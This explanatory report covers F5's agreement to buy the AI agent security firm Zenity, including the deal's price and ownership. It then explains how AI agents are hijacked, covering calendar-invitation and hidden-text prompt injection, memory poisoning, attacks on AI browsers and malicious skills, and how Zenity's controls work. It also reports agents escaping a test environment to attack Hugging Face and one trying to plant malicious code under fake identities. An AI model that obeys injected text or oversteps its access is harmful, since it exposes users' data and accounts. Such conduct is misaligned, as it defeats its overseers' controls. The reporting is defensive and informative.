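# F5's agreement to buy the AI agent security company Zenity

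## What are F5 and Zenity, and what did they agree in December 2026?

On 3 December 2026, F5 agreed to buy Zenity, a start-up that secures AI agents, for about $700 million. F5 is a US company whose equipment and software manage and protect traffic to applications. An AI agent is software in which an AI model plans a series of steps and carries them out by calling tools, data sources and other programs. F5 signed a share purchase agreement for all of Zenity's issued shares, according to InsiderPost's *F5 to acquire Zenity for $700 million* (2026), an AI-prepared summary of F5's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. F5 expects to complete the purchase between January and March 2027, but regulators must approve it first.

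### What F5 sells

F5 was founded in 1996 and is based in Seattle. Its shares trade on Nasdaq, and in its 2025 financial year it had revenue of $3.09 billion and about 6,600 employees. It began with application delivery controllers, machines that sit in front of a company's servers and distribute incoming requests among them.

When a customer opens a bank's website to check a balance, the browser sends a request to the bank's public address. An F5 device, or F5 software running on an ordinary computer, receives the request before the server that holds the account pages does. The F5 system decrypts the request and passes it through a web application firewall, which looks for signs of attack, such as a database command typed into the username box. If the request looks harmless, the system forwards it to a bank server with spare capacity. This last step is called load balancing and was F5's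 original business. The reply returns to the customer by the same route.

The bank's phone app works in a similar way but doesn't fetch a page. It sends an account number to an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another, and gets back only data, such as the balance. An attacker can write a program that sends the same API one account number after another, so companies buy protection for APIs as well as for web pages. GIXtools' *F5 grabs agentic AI startup Fletch to bolster security platform* lists both kinds of protection among the functions of F5's platform, along with encryption and defence against floods of traffic meant to knock a site offline. APIs matter more than web pages for the Zenity purchase because AI agents do most of their work through APIs.

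F5 sells these functions as BIG-IP, NGINX and Distributed Cloud Services, the three product families named in its annual report, as reproduced in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*. Customers can buy BIG-IP, the descendant of the original machines, as hardware or software. NGINX (pronounced "engine x") is a web server that the Russian developer Igor Sysoev released in 2004. A large share of the world's websites run on its free version, and F5 sells a paid one. Distributed Cloud customers rent similar functions as a service instead of running them on their own machines.

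Hardware is still a large part of F5's business. The company reported revenue of $865 million for April to June 2026, somewhat more than the price of Zenity. Services brought in $402 million, systems $240 million and software $223 million. Systems revenue grew by 32% over the year and software revenue by 7%.

In October 2025, F5 disclosed that an intruder had kept long-term access to its systems and copied files from them, according to the annual report text at Quiver Quantitative. F5 is an attractive target because it reads its customers' decrypted traffic. The breach is relevant to anyone deciding whether to let F5 supervise their AI agents as well as their web traffic.

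F5 was already selling AI security before it approached Zenity. Its AI Security Platform, launched in June 2026, runs in customers' own data centres and in public clouds. The analyst firm Futurum counts Zenity as F5's fourth AI-related purchase since June 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *F5 Zenity Acquisition*.

### From employees' home-made apps to AI agents

Ben Kliger, now chief executive, and Michael Bargury, now chief technology officer, founded Zenity in 2021. Both had served in Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, and then worked on cloud security at Microsoft, according to CTech's *Zenity comes out of stealth with $5 million Seed round* (2021).

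Zenity's first product was designed to secure low-code and no-code tools, not AI agents. These tools let people with little or no programming skill assemble applications from ready-made parts. With Microsoft's Power Platform, for example, a manager might build a small program that copies each new order form into a spreadsheet and emails the warehouse. The program handles company data, but the security department may not know it exists. According to SiliconANGLE's *Israeli security governance platform startup Zenity raises $16.5M* (2023), Kliger and Bargury had seen organisations struggle with this while at Microsoft. Zenity's software scanned the parts of every such application for breaches of the customer's security policy, such as a risky third-party component or a way for data to leak.

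According to its own timeline, Zenity began in November 2023 to secure "copilots", the AI assistants that software makers were then building into office programs. It says it was the first company to do so. It added support for Microsoft 365 Copilot in May 2024, and Microsoft's venture arm, M12, invested two months later. In August 2025 the company's research group, Zenity Labs, published AgentFlayer, a set of attacks that take over AI agents without the victim clicking on anything. By then Zenity was presenting itself as an AI agent security company.

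The step was smaller than it sounds. To a security department, an agent that a sales manager has set up is one more home-made application with access to company data, and the department still needs to know how many of these exist, who built them and what they can reach. The order-form program does the same thing every time, so a scan of its parts reveals most of what it will ever do, but an agent chooses its steps as it runs and may choose differently next time. A scan can still show that the agent has more access than it needs, but somebody also has to watch what it does with that access while it runs.

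Reported headcounts for Zenity range from more than 230 to 260. Zenity (2026) gave the lower figure in August 2026, KBY Technologies repeats a figure of about 250 from the trade publication GovInfoSecurity, and Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* (2026) gives 260. Hiring since the summer could explain the whole difference. Reports also disagree about where the company is based. Otto (2026), in *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*, calls it New York-based, while Globes places it in Tel Aviv. Both fit Zenity's own description, which puts research and development in Tel Aviv and sales and operations in New York. Most of the staff are in Israel, where News1's *חברת F5 רוכשת את זניטי הישראלית במזומן ובמניות במעל 900 מיליון דולר* (2026) counts 160 employees.

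Zenity has more than 50 enterprise customers, according to GovInfoSecurity as cited by KBY Technologies. Most are from the Global 2000, a list of the world's biggest public companies. Zenity says that many of the Fortune 50, the largest US companies by revenue, are among its longest-standing customers. It also says its revenue tripled in each of the past two years, but doesn't say from what base. The only customer it names in its August funding announcement is SoftBank Corp., the Japanese telecoms company, whose security chief praises the product. SoftBank Corp. is not a fully independent customer, because it belongs to the same group as SoftBank Vision Fund 2, which invested in that funding round.

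### One assistant, one calendar invitation

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that can read their calendars and files, and an employee asks it to help them prepare for tomorrow's meetings. The AI model behind the assistant decides to open the calendar, look for the files related to each meeting and write a briefing. The assistant is an agent because the model chose this sequence of steps, rather than a programmer. Each step is a request to an API, such as the calendar's or the file store's. Agents often make these requests with the employee's own authority, as Otto notes, so the file store will return anything the employee could have opened.

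Now an outsider sends the employee an invitation. In its description, the outsider has written that whoever prepares for the meeting should gather any files with passwords in them and send them to a certain address. The employee never looks at the description, but the assistant reads it because reading the calendar is its job. The model then receives the outsider's sentence as text alongside the employee's request, and if it fails to distinguish the two, it may act on both.

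This is called prompt injection, in which text makes an AI model follow an attacker's instructions. Security researchers call it indirect when, as here, the attacker hides the text in something the agent will read. Kunal Anand, F5's chief product officer, used the example of the calendar invitation in a blog post about the purchase. Zenity says its researchers carried out a similar attack, using one malicious invitation to hijack Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, and get into an unlocked vault of the password manager 1Password.

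One answer is a guardrail, a rule (or a model applying a rule) that limits what an AI system may receive, say or do. A guardrail for this assistant might forbid sending files to addresses outside the company. Inline enforcement means inspecting a request on its way to its destination and allowing, changing or blocking it before it arrives. Software that instead checks the assistant's logs every hour would discover the theft only after the files had gone. F5's firewall already inspects web traffic inline, including the bank customer's request above.

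Employees have good reasons to send files to outsiders, such as clients, and so do agents working for them. Theft and a legitimate transfer can look identical in network traffic. "A perfectly valid request can still be the wrong action," Anand wrote in the post, which Otto quotes. To tell them apart, a control needs what the two companies call agent context, which is knowledge of what an agent is, what it can reach and what it is supposed to be doing. Here, the useful context is that the employee asked for a briefing, which does not require posting passwords to a stranger.

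F5's case for the purchase rests on that division. F5 sits in the path of the traffic but lacks the context that Zenity has. Anand wrote that Zenity on its own can enforce its rules only "to the extent of its integrations", meaning as far as the makers of each agent platform allow. Zenity claimed more in August, when it described a unified layer that could allow, modify or block an action before it happened, for agents built on any framework. Both statements come from people with something to sell. Anand's is probably nearer the truth because it concedes a limit in a product that F5 is about to own, though that limit is also F5's reason for buying it.

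### From funding round to signature

On 3 August 2026, four months before the agreement, Zenity announced that it had raised $125 million in a Series C, a later-stage round of venture capital, led by the investment firm Norwest. SiliconANGLE's *Israeli startup Zenity bags $125M in funding to build the security layer* (2026) put the total raised since the company's founding at $185 million, about the sum of the four main rounds on Zenity's timeline ($5 million, $16.5 million, $38 million and $125 million). Zenity said it would spend the new money on its platform, on Zenity Labs and on expansion, particularly in Europe and Asia-Pacific.

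On 28 October, F5's shares fell by about 20% after it forecast slower revenue growth and lower profit margins for fiscal 2027, which had begun on 1 October. They fell even though F5 had beaten Wall Street's estimates for the quarter just ended. Bishop (2026), in *F5 stock suffers worst day in more than a decade*, reports that F5 also planned to double its team of specialist AI security sellers and to more than double its marketing in that area. F5 told investors about these plans five weeks before it signed the agreement to buy Zenity.

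The Israeli business newspaper Calcalist first reported the talks on 30 November and valued the deal at about $1 billion in cash and shares. Faisal (2026) summarised the report the next day in *F5 in Talks to Buy AI Agent Security Startup Zenity*, warning that the talks could still fall through. Neither company had confirmed anything by then.

F5 and Zenity signed the agreement on 3 December 2026, and F5 announced the purchase the same day in a press release that Targeted News Service carried with a Seattle and New York dateline. The announced price of about $700 million excludes shares that F5 will give Zenity's employees to retain them, and some Israeli reports put the figure at $900 million or more. *F5 to Buy AI Agent Security Startup Zenity for $700 Million* (Faisal, 2026) calls 3 December a Wednesday, but it was a Thursday.

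The shares and the money will change hands at the closing, which F5 expects in the second quarter of its fiscal 2027. Deutscher (2026), in *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M*, gives the timing as "by next April". F5 plans to borrow part of the price, but InsiderPost notes that the closing is not subject to a financing condition, so trouble arranging the loan would not by itself release F5 from the purchase. The closing does require regulators' approval, and a slow review could delay it.

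## How much is F5 paying, and why do reports give different prices?

F5 puts the price at about $700 million. Israeli newspapers have reported $900 million and more, probably because they include Zenity's cash and the shares that F5 will give Zenity's staff, both of which F5 leaves out. Reports of F5's announcement don't give an amount for either, so the prices can only be reconciled approximately.

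### What F5 has agreed to pay

F5 reported the agreement on 4 December on Form 8-K, which US listed companies use to announce important events. Because F5 is buying all of Zenity's shares, it takes over the whole company, including its contracts, staff and any debts or lawsuits.

The price is "cash-free and debt-free", meaning the two sides value the business as if it had no cash or debt, then adjust the payment at closing for Zenity's actual cash and debt. If Zenity had $60 million in cash and $10 million in debt that day, F5 would pay about $750 million for the shares, which is the roughly $700 million price plus the $50 million difference. EconoTimes' *F5 Plans to Acquire Zenity for Approximately $700 Million* (2026) also mentions "customary adjustments", which in most such deals include one for unpaid bills.

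The shares for Zenity's staff, known as retention equity, are in addition to the price. Employees usually receive such shares in instalments over several years, and anyone who resigns early loses the rest. A buyer can reasonably leave these shares out of the price because they pay for future work. Both EconoTimes and Faisal mention the retention equity, but neither gives its value.

F5 will pay with its own cash and a new senior unsecured term loan of up to $500 million, according to InsiderPost. A term loan is a lump sum that the borrower repays by a fixed date. "Unsecured" means that F5 pledges no assets as collateral, and "senior" means that the lender is repaid before holders of any junior debt if F5 goes bankrupt. The Jerusalem Post's *Huge exit* names the lender as Bank of America.

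If F5 borrows the full $500 million, it needs about $200 million of its own money to reach the announced price of $700 million. It has $1.62 billion in cash, according to News1's *F5 במגעים לרכישת זניטי הישראלית בכמיליארד דולר* (2026), so it could buy Zenity without borrowing. The absence of a financing condition is therefore a smaller risk for F5 than for a buyer that needed a loan. News1 put F5's market value at $18.4 billion, so the price is just under 4% of that.

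### Where $900 million and $1 billion come from

On 30 November, Calcalist reported a price of about $1 billion in cash and shares. The next day, NEWSru.co.il's *F5 хочет купить израильский стартап за 800 млн долларов* (2026) cited the Israeli business newspaper TheMarker's estimate of $750 million to $850 million, also in cash and shares. After the signing, Globes reported $900 million, with $750 million in cash and $150 million in stock. The Jerusalem Post also gave roughly $900 million, but said "additional components" and retention equity would bring the total close to $1 billion.

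Zenity's own cash could explain why Globes reports that F5 is paying $750 million in cash instead of $700 million. Zenity raised $125 million in August, but about $10 million of that went to employees and founders who were selling some of their shares, according to Calcalist's *Zenity raises $125 million Series C*. That left about $115 million for the company. The table shows how the total price changes with how much cash Zenity has left at closing, assuming Globes is right about the $150 million of stock.

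| Zenity's cash at closing, minus its debt | F5's payment for the shares | Total with $150 million of stock |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $700 million | $850 million |
| $50 million | $750 million | $900 million |
| $115 million | $815 million | $965 million |
| $175 million | $875 million | $1,025 million |

With $50 million of cash, the totals match the figures in Globes exactly. With $115 million, they come close to the $1 billion reported during the talks. The $175 million is roughly all the money investors have put into the company, which is the $185 million it has raised minus the $10 million that went to the sellers in August. Zenity could have that much left only if its customers had covered all its costs since 2021.

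Fifty million dollars looks a little low, though. If Zenity received $115 million in August and has $50 million at closing, then over five to eight months it will have spent $65 million more than it took in, or $8 million to $13 million a month. That is fast for a company of about 250 people that, Kliger told Calcalist, already has tens of millions of dollars in annual revenue. The definition of debt may explain part of the difference, because buyers often count bonuses triggered by the sale and advisers' unpaid fees as debt.

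The stock is harder to account for. If Globes' $150 million is the retention equity, it averages about $580,000 for each of Zenity's 260 employees. But Globes also reports that investors will receive F5 shares, and F5 has no reason to pay venture capital funds to stay. The Jerusalem Post adds the retention equity on top of $900 million, which leaves a $200 million gap between F5's price and that figure. Zenity's cash can't explain the whole gap, since even the full $175 million would be too little. Globes' breakdown is more believable because it leaves less unexplained.

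Reports put Zenity's price at $1 billion and, three days later, at $700 million, but the evidence that the price fell is weak. Faisal points out that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first included stock and the second excludes the retention equity. The estimates from Calcalist and TheMarker, a day apart, already differed by at least $150 million. F5 may have bargained the price down, but both figures could also describe the same deal.

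### The August valuation

Globes reports that Zenity raised money in August at a valuation of $500 million. F5's figure of $700 million is 40% higher and the $900 million Globes reports is 80% higher, which is why the newspaper says Zenity's value nearly doubled in less than four months. Deutscher, citing CTech, also puts the price $200 million above the last valuation. Zenity hasn't confirmed the $500 million. Kliger declined to disclose the valuation in August, according to Gordon's *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity’s $125 million Norwest-led round* (2026), and Globes gave none when it covered the round in *Israeli AI security co Zenity raises $125m* (2026).

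It is also unclear whether the $500 million includes the money Zenity was raising (a post-money valuation) or excludes it (a pre-money valuation). This matters because F5's $700 million excludes Zenity's cash. If the $500 million is post-money, about $115 million of it was the new cash, so investors valued the business itself at no more than $385 million, and F5's price is at least 82% higher. If it is pre-money, F5's price is at least 40% higher. Newspapers usually quote post-money valuations, so the larger increase is somewhat more likely.

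Investors who joined in August will gain less than either percentage because part of what they bought was cash, which F5 is buying dollar for dollar. Suppose F5 pays $750 million for all the shares. The August investors would make 50% if Zenity's valuation, including their investment, was $500 million, and about 22% if it was $615 million. The near-doubling that Globes reported overstates shareholders' gain if the $150 million of stock is pay for the staff's future work.

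### Who gets the money

Globes also reports who owns Zenity. Vertex Ventures and Upwest led its first funding round in 2021. Intel Capital led the $16.5 million round that Zenity (2023) announced, and Third Point Ventures and DTCP led the $38 million round that Zenity (2024) announced. The table uses the reported stakes to calculate each owner's share of $750 million in cash.

| Shareholder | Reported stake | Share of $750 million |
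|---|---|---|
| Ben Kliger, co-founder | 10% | $75 million |
| Michael Bargury, co-founder | 10% | $75 million |
| Vertex Ventures | about 15% | about $113 million |
| Intel Capital | 12–13% | $90–98 million |
| Third Point Ventures | about 10% | about $75 million |
| DTCP | about 10% | about $75 million |
| Upwest | 5–6% | $38–45 million |

Globes reports that the founders will each receive about $100 million in cash plus tens of millions more in shares, which doesn't match the $75 million figure. A 10% stake would bring $100 million in cash only if F5 paid $1 billion in cash. *אקזיט סייבר* (גלעד, 2026), the Hebrew version of the same report, gives each founder about $100 million in cash and shares together. That matches $75 million in cash plus $25 million in F5 shares, so the English version probably contains a translation error. The founders would then receive $50 million of the $150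 million in stock, leaving $100 million for everyone else.

Even $75 million may be too high. The stakes in the table add up to 72–74% of the company. The other 26–28% is split among Norwest, the four other new investors that Zenity named in August, Microsoft's venture arm, some smaller funds and the employees. At a post-money valuation of $500 million, the August round's $125 million bought a quarter of Zenity. If new investors had bought that entire quarter, almost nothing would be left for the employees.

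Either the older investors bought many of the new shares in the August round, or Globes' percentages date from before it. If the percentages are from before the round, the new shares will have cut each founder's stake from 10% to about 7.7%, or $58 million of the $750 million.

Globes' estimate for Vertex is more plausible. The newspaper expects the fund to make 20 to 30 times its first investment, which it made when Zenity was valued at $15 million. $750 million is 50 times that valuation, but Zenity issued new shares in each later round, which reduced the fraction of the company that Vertex's original shares represented. If Zenity sold a fifth of itself in each of its three later rounds, that fraction would have fallen by about half, and Vertex would make about 25 times its first investment.

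### What could delay the closing

Neither InsiderPost nor Otto names the regulators that must approve the purchase, but the most likely ones are the competition authorities in the US and Israel. If US law requires a merger filing, the first review normally lasts 30 days, and officials can add months by asking for more documents. F5 aims to close the purchase between January and March 2027, which leaves time for an ordinary review but perhaps not for an extended one.

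Competition officials have no obvious reason to extend it. NEWSru.co.il describes dozens of Israeli start-ups working on AI security and names Zenity, Noma and Onyx as the three leaders, so customers would still have other suppliers. Deutscher says F5 expects Zenity to cover uses that F5's current technology doesn't, which suggests the two companies' products overlap only partly.

Purchase agreements usually also let the buyer withdraw if the company it is buying suffers serious, lasting harm before closing, and they set a date after which either side may end the agreement. Press reports of this deal mention neither such a date nor a break-up fee. F5's accounts after the closing should show what it paid and how much cash it acquired with Zenity, and therefore whether the $50 million guess was right.

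## How can an outsider take over a company's AI agent?

The usual way to take over an AI agent is indirect prompt injection, as in the calendar invitation example. The attacker doesn't need a password or a bug in the agent's code. The attack works because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, and the agent has permission to act on the model's output.

### Why a model can mistake data for an instruction

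When an employee asks an AI assistant to prepare for tomorrow's meetings, the software around the model assembles one long text. The developer's standing rules come first, then the employee's request. Once the assistant has opened the calendar, the software adds the text of the invitations. The model processes all of this as one sequence and generates what comes next, which may be a reply to the employee or a request to a tool.

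Developers try to keep the parts separate by putting markers between them and training models to give the employee's request priority over anything in a calendar entry. But the markers are more items in the same sequence, and training makes the right response likely without guaranteeing it. Large language models, which most agents use, "cannot inherently distinguish" trusted instructions from untrusted content, according to *ZombieAgent*, a report by Radware, a security company that competes with F5.

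Databases have a similar weakness. If an attacker types a database command into a username box, a badly written website may run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command and the username to the database separately, so the database never treats the username as a command. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from data. In December 2025, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and wrote that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate the problem, because it was writing about its own AI browser, ChatGPT Atlas.

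A chatbot with no tools that follows a stranger's instruction can, at worst, give a wrong or misleading answer. An agent that makes the same mistake can delete a file or send an email, because it is already logged in to the employee's accounts. The damage an attacker can do therefore depends largely on how much the agent can access.

### From the invitation to the stolen files

In F5's example, every step from the invitation to the theft is an ordinary request that the receiving system has good reason to accept.

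| Step | Why the system allows it |
|---|---|
| The outsider sends an invitation | Clients and suppliers send invitations all the time |
| The assistant reads the calendar | The employee may read it and has asked for a briefing |
| The assistant searches the file store for passwords | The employee may search these files |
| The assistant opens the files it finds | The employee may open them |
| The assistant sends the files to an outside address | The employee may send files to clients |

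A permission check only determines whether an account may make a given request. The assistant uses the employee's account, so all its requests pass. Anand wrote in the post that Otto quotes, "every step was permitted, but the intent was not followed."

Forbidding the assistant to send files outside the company would stop this theft but also block legitimate transfers to clients. Distinguishing theft from legitimate transfers requires context about the agent, which F5 expects Zenity to supply.

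A hidden instruction can take effect after a delay. In one demonstration on Google's Gemini assistant, researchers hid instructions in calendar events that the user hadn't expanded on the screen. The instructions could take effect when the user later typed an ordinary reply such as "Thanks", according to Information Security Buzz. The researchers made Gemini open malicious websites, operate smart home devices and put the user into a Zoom meeting.

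### What Zenity Labs has demonstrated

Zenity's researchers presented AgentFlayer on 6 August 2025 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Zenity (2025) described it as a set of working attacks on ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Salesforce Einstein, two Microsoft products and the programming assistant Cursor.

To attack ChatGPT, the researchers hid an instruction in a Google document, in white text too small to notice. ChatGPT then retrieved data from the victim's connected Google Drive. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reports that sharing the document with the victim was enough. Zenity later described the document as "uploaded to ChatGPT", which would normally require the victim to do something. Zenity's announcement called the whole set of attacks "0click" (requiring no action by the victim), but *AgentFlayer*, a summary on Zenity's website,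 claims this only for "several scenarios". The researchers also planted false entries in ChatGPT's memory, so the attack continued in the victim's later sessions.

Companies use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build their own agents. Microsoft had presented on stage a customer support agent built with it, and Zenity showed that such an agent could leak entire customer databases. Zenity also found more than 3,000 Copilot Studio agents in use that could reveal their internal tools to outsiders. Its list of findings from August 2026 includes a "critical vulnerability" in Copilot Studio, which is probably this one.

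The other AgentFlayer attacks also used ordinary material. A fake support case made Salesforce Einstein redirect a company's customer messages to the attacker, and a work ticket made Cursor leak developers' passwords. OpenAI and Microsoft's Copilot Studio team issued patches. Several other makers, which Zenity didn't name, declined, saying their products were working as intended.

In March 2026, Zenity published its calendar attack on Perplexity's Comet browser. The calendar invitation made Comet search the user's computer and send files to an outside server. A variant took over the user's 1Password account. The user was already signed in, so Comet could use the password manager as the user would, without breaking its encryption. According to Zenity, 1Password attributed the root cause to Perplexity's browser. CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities*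 reports that Perplexity had issued a fix that February. The researchers got around Perplexity's block on file access twice, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*.

Even a zero-click attack usually needs the victim to ask the agent for something, such as a summary of the inbox. Reports disagree about what else the Comet attack required of the victim. CyberScoop says the victim had to accept the invitation, while Notebookcheck says the victim didn't have to click on anything.

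Zenity returned to Black Hat on 5 August 2026 to present attacks on five AI browsers. It calls this type of attack PleaseFix.

| Browser | What Zenity demonstrated |
|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome (Anthropic) | After an email with hidden instructions, it leaked the user's Gmail, shared their Google Drive with the attacker and helped take over their Slack and X accounts |
| ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI) | After a comment on a social media post, it sent phishing messages to the user's WhatsApp contacts and, in another test, ordered goods from Amazon for the attacker |
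| Comet (Perplexity) | It gave the attacker remote control of the user's computer, through AI tools installed there |
| Gemini in Chrome (Google) | It deleted servers in the user's Amazon cloud account |
| Copilot in Edge (Microsoft) | It corrupted a database |

A browser's same-origin policy normally prevents a page on one site from reading data on another. But an AI browser works across every site where the user is logged in, so a comment on X can lead it to send a message on WhatsApp. To take over the Slack account, the attacker started a password reset or sign-in and had Claude pass on the verification code from the user's Gmail.

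The tests also exposed gaps in the makers' safeguards. OpenAI had blocked Atlas from pressing Amazon's final purchase button, but Atlas could place the order through Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant. The attack on Claude worked even in a mode that requires the user's approval before Claude acts.

Zenity reported its Claude findings to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic classified them as "informative", a label that usually means a report needs no immediate fix. OpenAI acknowledged the Atlas report in January. Neither company had patched the problem by the conference, according to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*. Atlas was due to close on 9 August anyway. Calcalist's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that some of the five makers issued fixes and others defended the behaviour as intended.

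OpenAI reacted much faster to AgentForger, a flaw in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents. An employee who clicked a specially prepared ChatGPT link would unknowingly create an agent that had access to their email and files, required no approvals and followed the attacker's instructions. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) says that OpenAI fixed this within four days of the report in June 2026 by removing the part of the link that could carry instructions. Atlas was harder to fix because an AI browser has to read web pages and act on them to be useful.

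Most of what is known about these attacks comes from Zenity, which sells protection against them. But OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity changed their products in response, which they would be unlikely to do if the attacks didn't work. Other companies have found similar flaws. In September 2025, Radware researcher Zvika Babo reported a way to make ChatGPT leak data from Gmail, Outlook and other services, and OpenAI fixed it that December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. The browser maker Brave found a separate flaw in Comet. The Gemini calendar research is less clearly independent of Zenity, because Zenity's *Black Hat SecTor*, a page about its conference appearances, includes a talk on the same kind of attack.

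### Attacks on real victims

All of these attacks were demonstrations by researchers, and documented attacks on real victims are much rarer. When Zenity released AgentFlayer in 2025, Kliger said attackers were "already exploiting these systems in production", but Zenity named no victim in the announcement. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* notes that the browser research of August 2026 did not confirm widespread exploitation.

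The best-documented criminal case among Zenity's findings involves skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent follows to do a particular job. Developers download them from public registries. Attackers copied legitimate skills and published the copies on skills.sh, a registry run by the software company Vercel. They left the copies harmless long enough to build a good reputation, then added instructions to search developers' computers for passwords and access keys and send any they found to the attackers.

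Zenity revealed the campaign in August 2026, and Vercel and GitHub removed the listings within hours. The affected family of skills had well over a million installs, but that figure may overstate the number of victims. Some installs may date from before the attackers added the harmful instructions, and some agents may never have run them. Zenity didn't say how many passwords were stolen or how many companies were affected.

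Unlike in the calendar attack, the developer chose to install the skill, so the harmful text arrived as instructions the agent was supposed to follow. Even a model that could perfectly separate instructions from data might have obeyed them.

### Agents that go wrong without an attacker

An agent can also do harm without instructions from an outsider. *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026), an article by the computer security non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, calls it a "scope violation" when an agent goes beyond the task, authority or access it was supposed to have. In one of its examples, a purchasing agent that should only suggest suppliers emails one of them to ask for a quote. In another, an agent trying to resolve an IT ticket gives itself more privileges or changes a cloud system's settings without approval.

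Real cases have been more serious. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating hacked their way out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, even though nobody had hijacked them. OpenAI described the incident in two technical reports (Kahn, 2026).

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed a case in which an agent that no one had hijacked tried to hijack another one. During a routine evaluation, the agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and invented fake identities to pressure the person who maintained it. According to LMG Security's *AI vs. AI* (2026), the agent worked out that an AI assistant was helping to run the project and wrote text that the assistant could read but people couldn't see.

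A filter that looks for hidden instructions may catch the calendar invitation, but it won't help when the purchasing agent emails a supplier on its own, because there are no hidden instructions to find. Limiting what agents can access reduces the damage in both cases.

### How many companies have had an incident

In April 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance published a survey in which 47% of respondents said their organisation had experienced a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year. The 445 responses came from IT and security professionals in September and November 2025. Zenity commissioned the survey, paid for it and helped write the questions, according to the Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). The Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

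The announcement does not define "incident", so respondents could have counted anything from a theft of customer data to an agent that opened the wrong folder, whether or not an attacker was involved. The share of companies that have had an agent hijacked is probably much lower than 47%.

A second Alliance survey, published five days later, put the share with an agent-related incident at 65%, based on 418 responses. *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026) reports that Token Security, another company that sells protection for AI agents, commissioned the survey. The two surveys' figures differ by 18 percentage points. With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about seven points, so the surveys must have differed in whom they reached or what they asked.

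Zenity's survey also found that 53% of respondents said their agents exceeded their permissions occasionally or sometimes, while 8% said this never happened. Kliger concluded that such violations are "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", apparently by counting everyone who hadn't answered "never". That is too strong, since "occasionally" isn't routine and some of the remaining 39% may not have known. Only 16% were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents, so some companies may also have had incidents without noticing.

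### The OWASP and MITRE lists

Security teams use two public lists to check whether they have considered the main ways an agent can fail. One is the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025 by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit known for its list of the most serious risks to websites. The first entry, "agent goal hijack", covers the calendar invitation attack. Other entries cover compromised add-ons such as the malicious skills, false information planted in an agent's memory, and "rogue agents" that depart from their task.

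MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems, arranged by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as getting in or stealing data. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains it. A company might use the OWASP list to decide which risks to address and ATLAS to work through how an attack would unfold. Stevens (2026), in *Mapping the Agent Before Anyone Attacks It*, checks a sample agent on Google's cloud against both. The first protection Stevens adds is a rule that blocks every tool request unless a policy explicitly allows it.

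Zenity has helped to write both the OWASP list and ATLAS. Zenity Labs co-leads the list, according to Otto, and Bargury is a core contributor to ATLAS, according to his speaker biography at the security conference LABScon. These roles suggest that other specialists value Zenity's research. But if Zenity's product covered every item on the OWASP list, that would be weak evidence in its favour, because Zenity helped choose the items.

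## How does Zenity decide what an agent may do?

Zenity's software finds a company's agents, works out what each one can access, and checks what they do against the company's rules. Some checks use fixed rules, such as a list of permitted email domains. Others use an AI model to judge whether an action fits what the user asked for. Zenity can block an action only if the action is sent to it first and held until Zenity responds, which is usually up to the maker of the agent platform.

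F5 divides the product into five capabilities, which Otto lists. Zenity's website arranges them differently, and "authorization" seems to correspond there to Boundaries, Zenity's engine for enforcing rules.

| Capability | What it does |
|---|---|
| Observability | Finds agents and records their settings, tools and data |
| Posture management | Compares settings and permissions with the company's policy |
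| Authorization | Allows, changes or blocks an action as an agent attempts it |
| Detection and response | Records what agents do and looks for attacks and mistakes |
| Endpoint security | Covers agents that run on employees' own computers |

Nearly all public detail about these functions comes from Zenity's manuals and sales pages, most of which are undated. Microsoft documents its side of one integration.

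### Finding an agent and its permissions

Suppose a sales manager at a retailer builds an agent that uses the orders database to answer questions such as "How many coats did we sell in November?" The agent only needs to read the orders, but the manager connected it through an account that can also change and delete them. The security department doesn't know the agent exists.

Zenity scans employees' computers and the platforms where employees build agents, then adds the agents it finds to an inventory. According to Zenity's *Stop Agent Risk Before Deployment*, each entry includes the agent's owner, settings, permissions and tools. An administrator has to connect each platform and install software on each computer, so the inventory probably misses agents wherever this hasn't been done.

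Posture management then compares the inventory with the company's policy. If the retailer's policy allows reporting agents only to read databases, the software flags the manager's agent. Deutscher gives almost the same example, an agent that can modify a database it only needs to read.

Listing an agent's permissions is easier than knowing which ones it needs. The software could infer this from the agent's written instructions or past behaviour, but both can mislead. For example, an agent that archives old orders every January would appear to need only read access if the software observed it from February to December.

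When the software finds a fault, it can alert someone or apply a fix automatically. Large companies need some automation because they can have so many resources to manage. One financial company that Zenity quotes has more than 150,000 agents, apps and other resources. According to Zenity's *AI Agent Security & Governance Platform*, another function, exposure management, tests which weaknesses an attacker could exploit so that staff can fix those first.

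The retailer's best fix is to give the agent a read-only database account. The database would then reject any deletion, even if Zenity failed to detect that the request was harmful.

### Turning a sentence into a rule

Replacing the account may take time, especially if other programs use it. Meanwhile, an administrator can type an instruction into Zenity, such as "The sales reporting agent must never change or delete orders." According to Zenity's *The Runtime Boundary for Autonomous AI*, an AI assistant turns the instruction into a working rule, which the administrator can review and edit. The software also warns if the new rule duplicates or contradicts an existing one.

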